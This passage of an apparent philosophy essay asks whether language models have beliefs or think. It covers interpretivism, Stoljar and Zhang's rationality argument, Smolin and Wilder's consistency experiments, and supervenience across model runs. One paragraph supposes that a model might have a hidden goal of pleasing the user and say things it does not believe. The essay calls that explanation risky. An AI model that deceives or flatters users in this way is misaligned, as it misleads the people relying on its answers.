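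*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) is more sceptical. It discusses Grindrod's argument that, on Millikan's theory of language, a model's words can be about the world if the model produces them by using a link between its internal states and the facts. It replies that a model could do this without mental states, and finds no strong evidence that models genuinely have the intentionality people ascribe to them. That reply is fair, since Grindrod's argument is about words. Goldstein and Levinstein's argument is about the internal states themselves, though they too deny that representations are enough for belief.

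They leave open whether models have the right dispositions to act. Some models now work as coding agents that break a task into parts, write code, run tests and change their plans when something fails. It is natural to say that such an agent believes there is an error in a certain file and wants to remove it. On an interpretivist view like Davidson's, the agent could have that belief and desire if its behaviour were stable enough to make sense as a whole.

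Users set the agent's goals, and Goldstein and Levinstein say that each session starts afresh. Some systems now have memory across conversations, but Shevlin notes that it may be tied to one user's account. Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious problem. A small change in the wording of a question can produce quite different behaviour, which makes it hard to say what the model believes.

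One response is that each session produces a separate agent with its own beliefs. Another is that the model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says things it doesn't believe. The second response seems risky because, unless we can identify the hidden beliefs independently, we could explain away any inconsistency as a lie.

### Whether language models are rational enough to think

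Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn't think*, argue that ChatGPT fails a condition that applies to every thinker:

1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational.
2. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational.
3. So ChatGPT doesn't think.

Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) explain in *How LLMs Might Think* that, in Stoljar and Zhang's argument, something is rational if most of its inferences are correct, and an inference is correct if its premises entail or support its conclusion. The argument's second premise doesn't depend on ChatGPT giving many wrong answers. Stoljar and Zhang hold that any evidence ChatGPT had would be about patterns of tokens, and that facts about tokens don't support conclusions about Paris or Mars. If its conclusions were also about tokens, its inferences might be correct, but it would be thinking only about tokens.

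The greater accuracy of newer models doesn't refute this premise, because a system could reach true conclusions from irrelevant evidence. Othello-GPT is a better objection. It received only lists of moves, but it seems to have formed states that represent the board, and it uses them to choose its next move. If larger models represent the world in a similar way, their evidence needn't be only about tokens. Stoljar and Zhang could reply that the step from tokens to the board is unjustified. But people also form beliefs about tables from the stimulation of their eyes, and we don't usually say that their evidence is only about their eyes.

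Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested a different part of rationality, whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. They gave several models 500 cases in each of three areas. The models had to judge whether a patient had kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was the werewolf, and which way the result of a social science experiment would go. For each case, they asked for three probability estimates and thirteen decisions.

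They then assumed that a single number z, between 0 and 1, represented the model's degree of belief about the case. For a yes-or-no decision, they used this formula:

logit P(yes) = α + β × logit(z), where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))

α and β depend only on the question, so they stay the same from case to case. Because β is positive, a higher degree of belief always makes "yes" more likely. If α were 1.39 and β were 2, for example, the probability of "yes" would be about 80% for a model with a z of 0.5 and about 20% for one with a z of 0.2.

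Smolin and Wilder estimated z from some of a model's responses and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions scored between 0.8 and 0.95 on a measure of how well they ranked the responses, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The predictions were much worse for weaker models. Smolin and Wilder also presented equivalent decisions in different ways, for example as a bet at two to one or as a rule to act if the probability was above one third. Weaker models often changed their decisions when the presentation changed, but GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models compared in detail, mostly didn't.

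This makes the instability objection less convincing for the best current models, at least for decisions of this kind. It doesn't show that Stoljar and Zhang's second premise is false, since someone who trusts horoscopes can have beliefs that fit together perfectly. Smolin and Wilder use behaviour as their base and concede that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that those results are evidence of belief.

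Gottlieb and colleagues reject the first premise instead. An incorrect inference is still an inference, and inferring is a kind of thinking, so something that makes incorrect inferences thinks. This is true of any one inference, but it doesn't quite show that a thinker could make only incorrect ones. Someone who made only illegal moves wouldn't be playing chess, even though a chess player can make an illegal move.

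But Stoljar and Zhang's own defence of the premise has a gap. They ask us to imagine a supposed thinker that never responds correctly to evidence, and say that we would do better to deny that it thinks. Even if they are right about that case, their definition of "rational" requires most inferences to be correct. A system that inferred correctly a third of the time would fail the definition, but it would be so different from their example that the example doesn't show it can't think.

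Gottlieb and colleagues suggest that if language models think at all, they probably only associate one thought with another, as someone might think of France on hearing "Paris". Their test is whether giving reasons can change a transition between thoughts. A woman who was once sick after eating fish may feel ill at the smell of it even when she knows the fish wasn't to blame. She can lose the association by repeatedly eating fish without getting sick, but not through argument. They claim that further training changes a model in the way those meals change her, and that talking to a model, though harder to classify, doesn't count as giving it reasons either.

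That last claim is hard to accept without a good argument. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that models adapt to examples and corrections within a conversation while their weights stay the same. This may only be complicated association, but so might some of what we call responding to reasons in people. Both this view and Stoljar and Zhang's deny that fluent conversation is enough to make something rational without the right connections behind it, but both allow that a complete duplicate of a thinker would think.

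### Duplicates of a running model

Suppose a language model has just said during a conversation that there is life on Mars. A complete duplicate of this running model would have the same chips in the same electrical states, the same surroundings and the same history. Even weak supervenience guarantees that two such duplicates in the same world have the same beliefs. But that would also be true if neither had any beliefs, so we can't infer from supervenience whether the original model has any.

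Psychophysical supervenience also doesn't settle whether the model believes what Ruth does, since they are physically very different. Even two copies of the same weights needn't be physical duplicates. If they run on different kinds of chip, we need something like functionalism to conclude that they share their beliefs. If they are in different conversations, their activations differ too, so they may not be in corresponding functional states.

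Smolin and Wilder measured how much these differences can matter. They had a Gemma model and DeepSeek 3.2 reason about the same case several times, and asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. Typically, about half of the variation in the answers about a single case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Answers that followed one piece of reasoning still helped to predict those that followed another, so the shared weights also made a difference. If these models have beliefs, some may be specific to a particular run, while others are shared by many runs of the same model.

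Two runs can diverge even if they begin with the same weights and the same question, because the software usually chooses each token partly at random. This is consistent with supervenience, since the runs differ physically as soon as the choices differ. But when one run of a model outputs "There is life on Mars", supervenience gives us no reason to think the next run will believe it.
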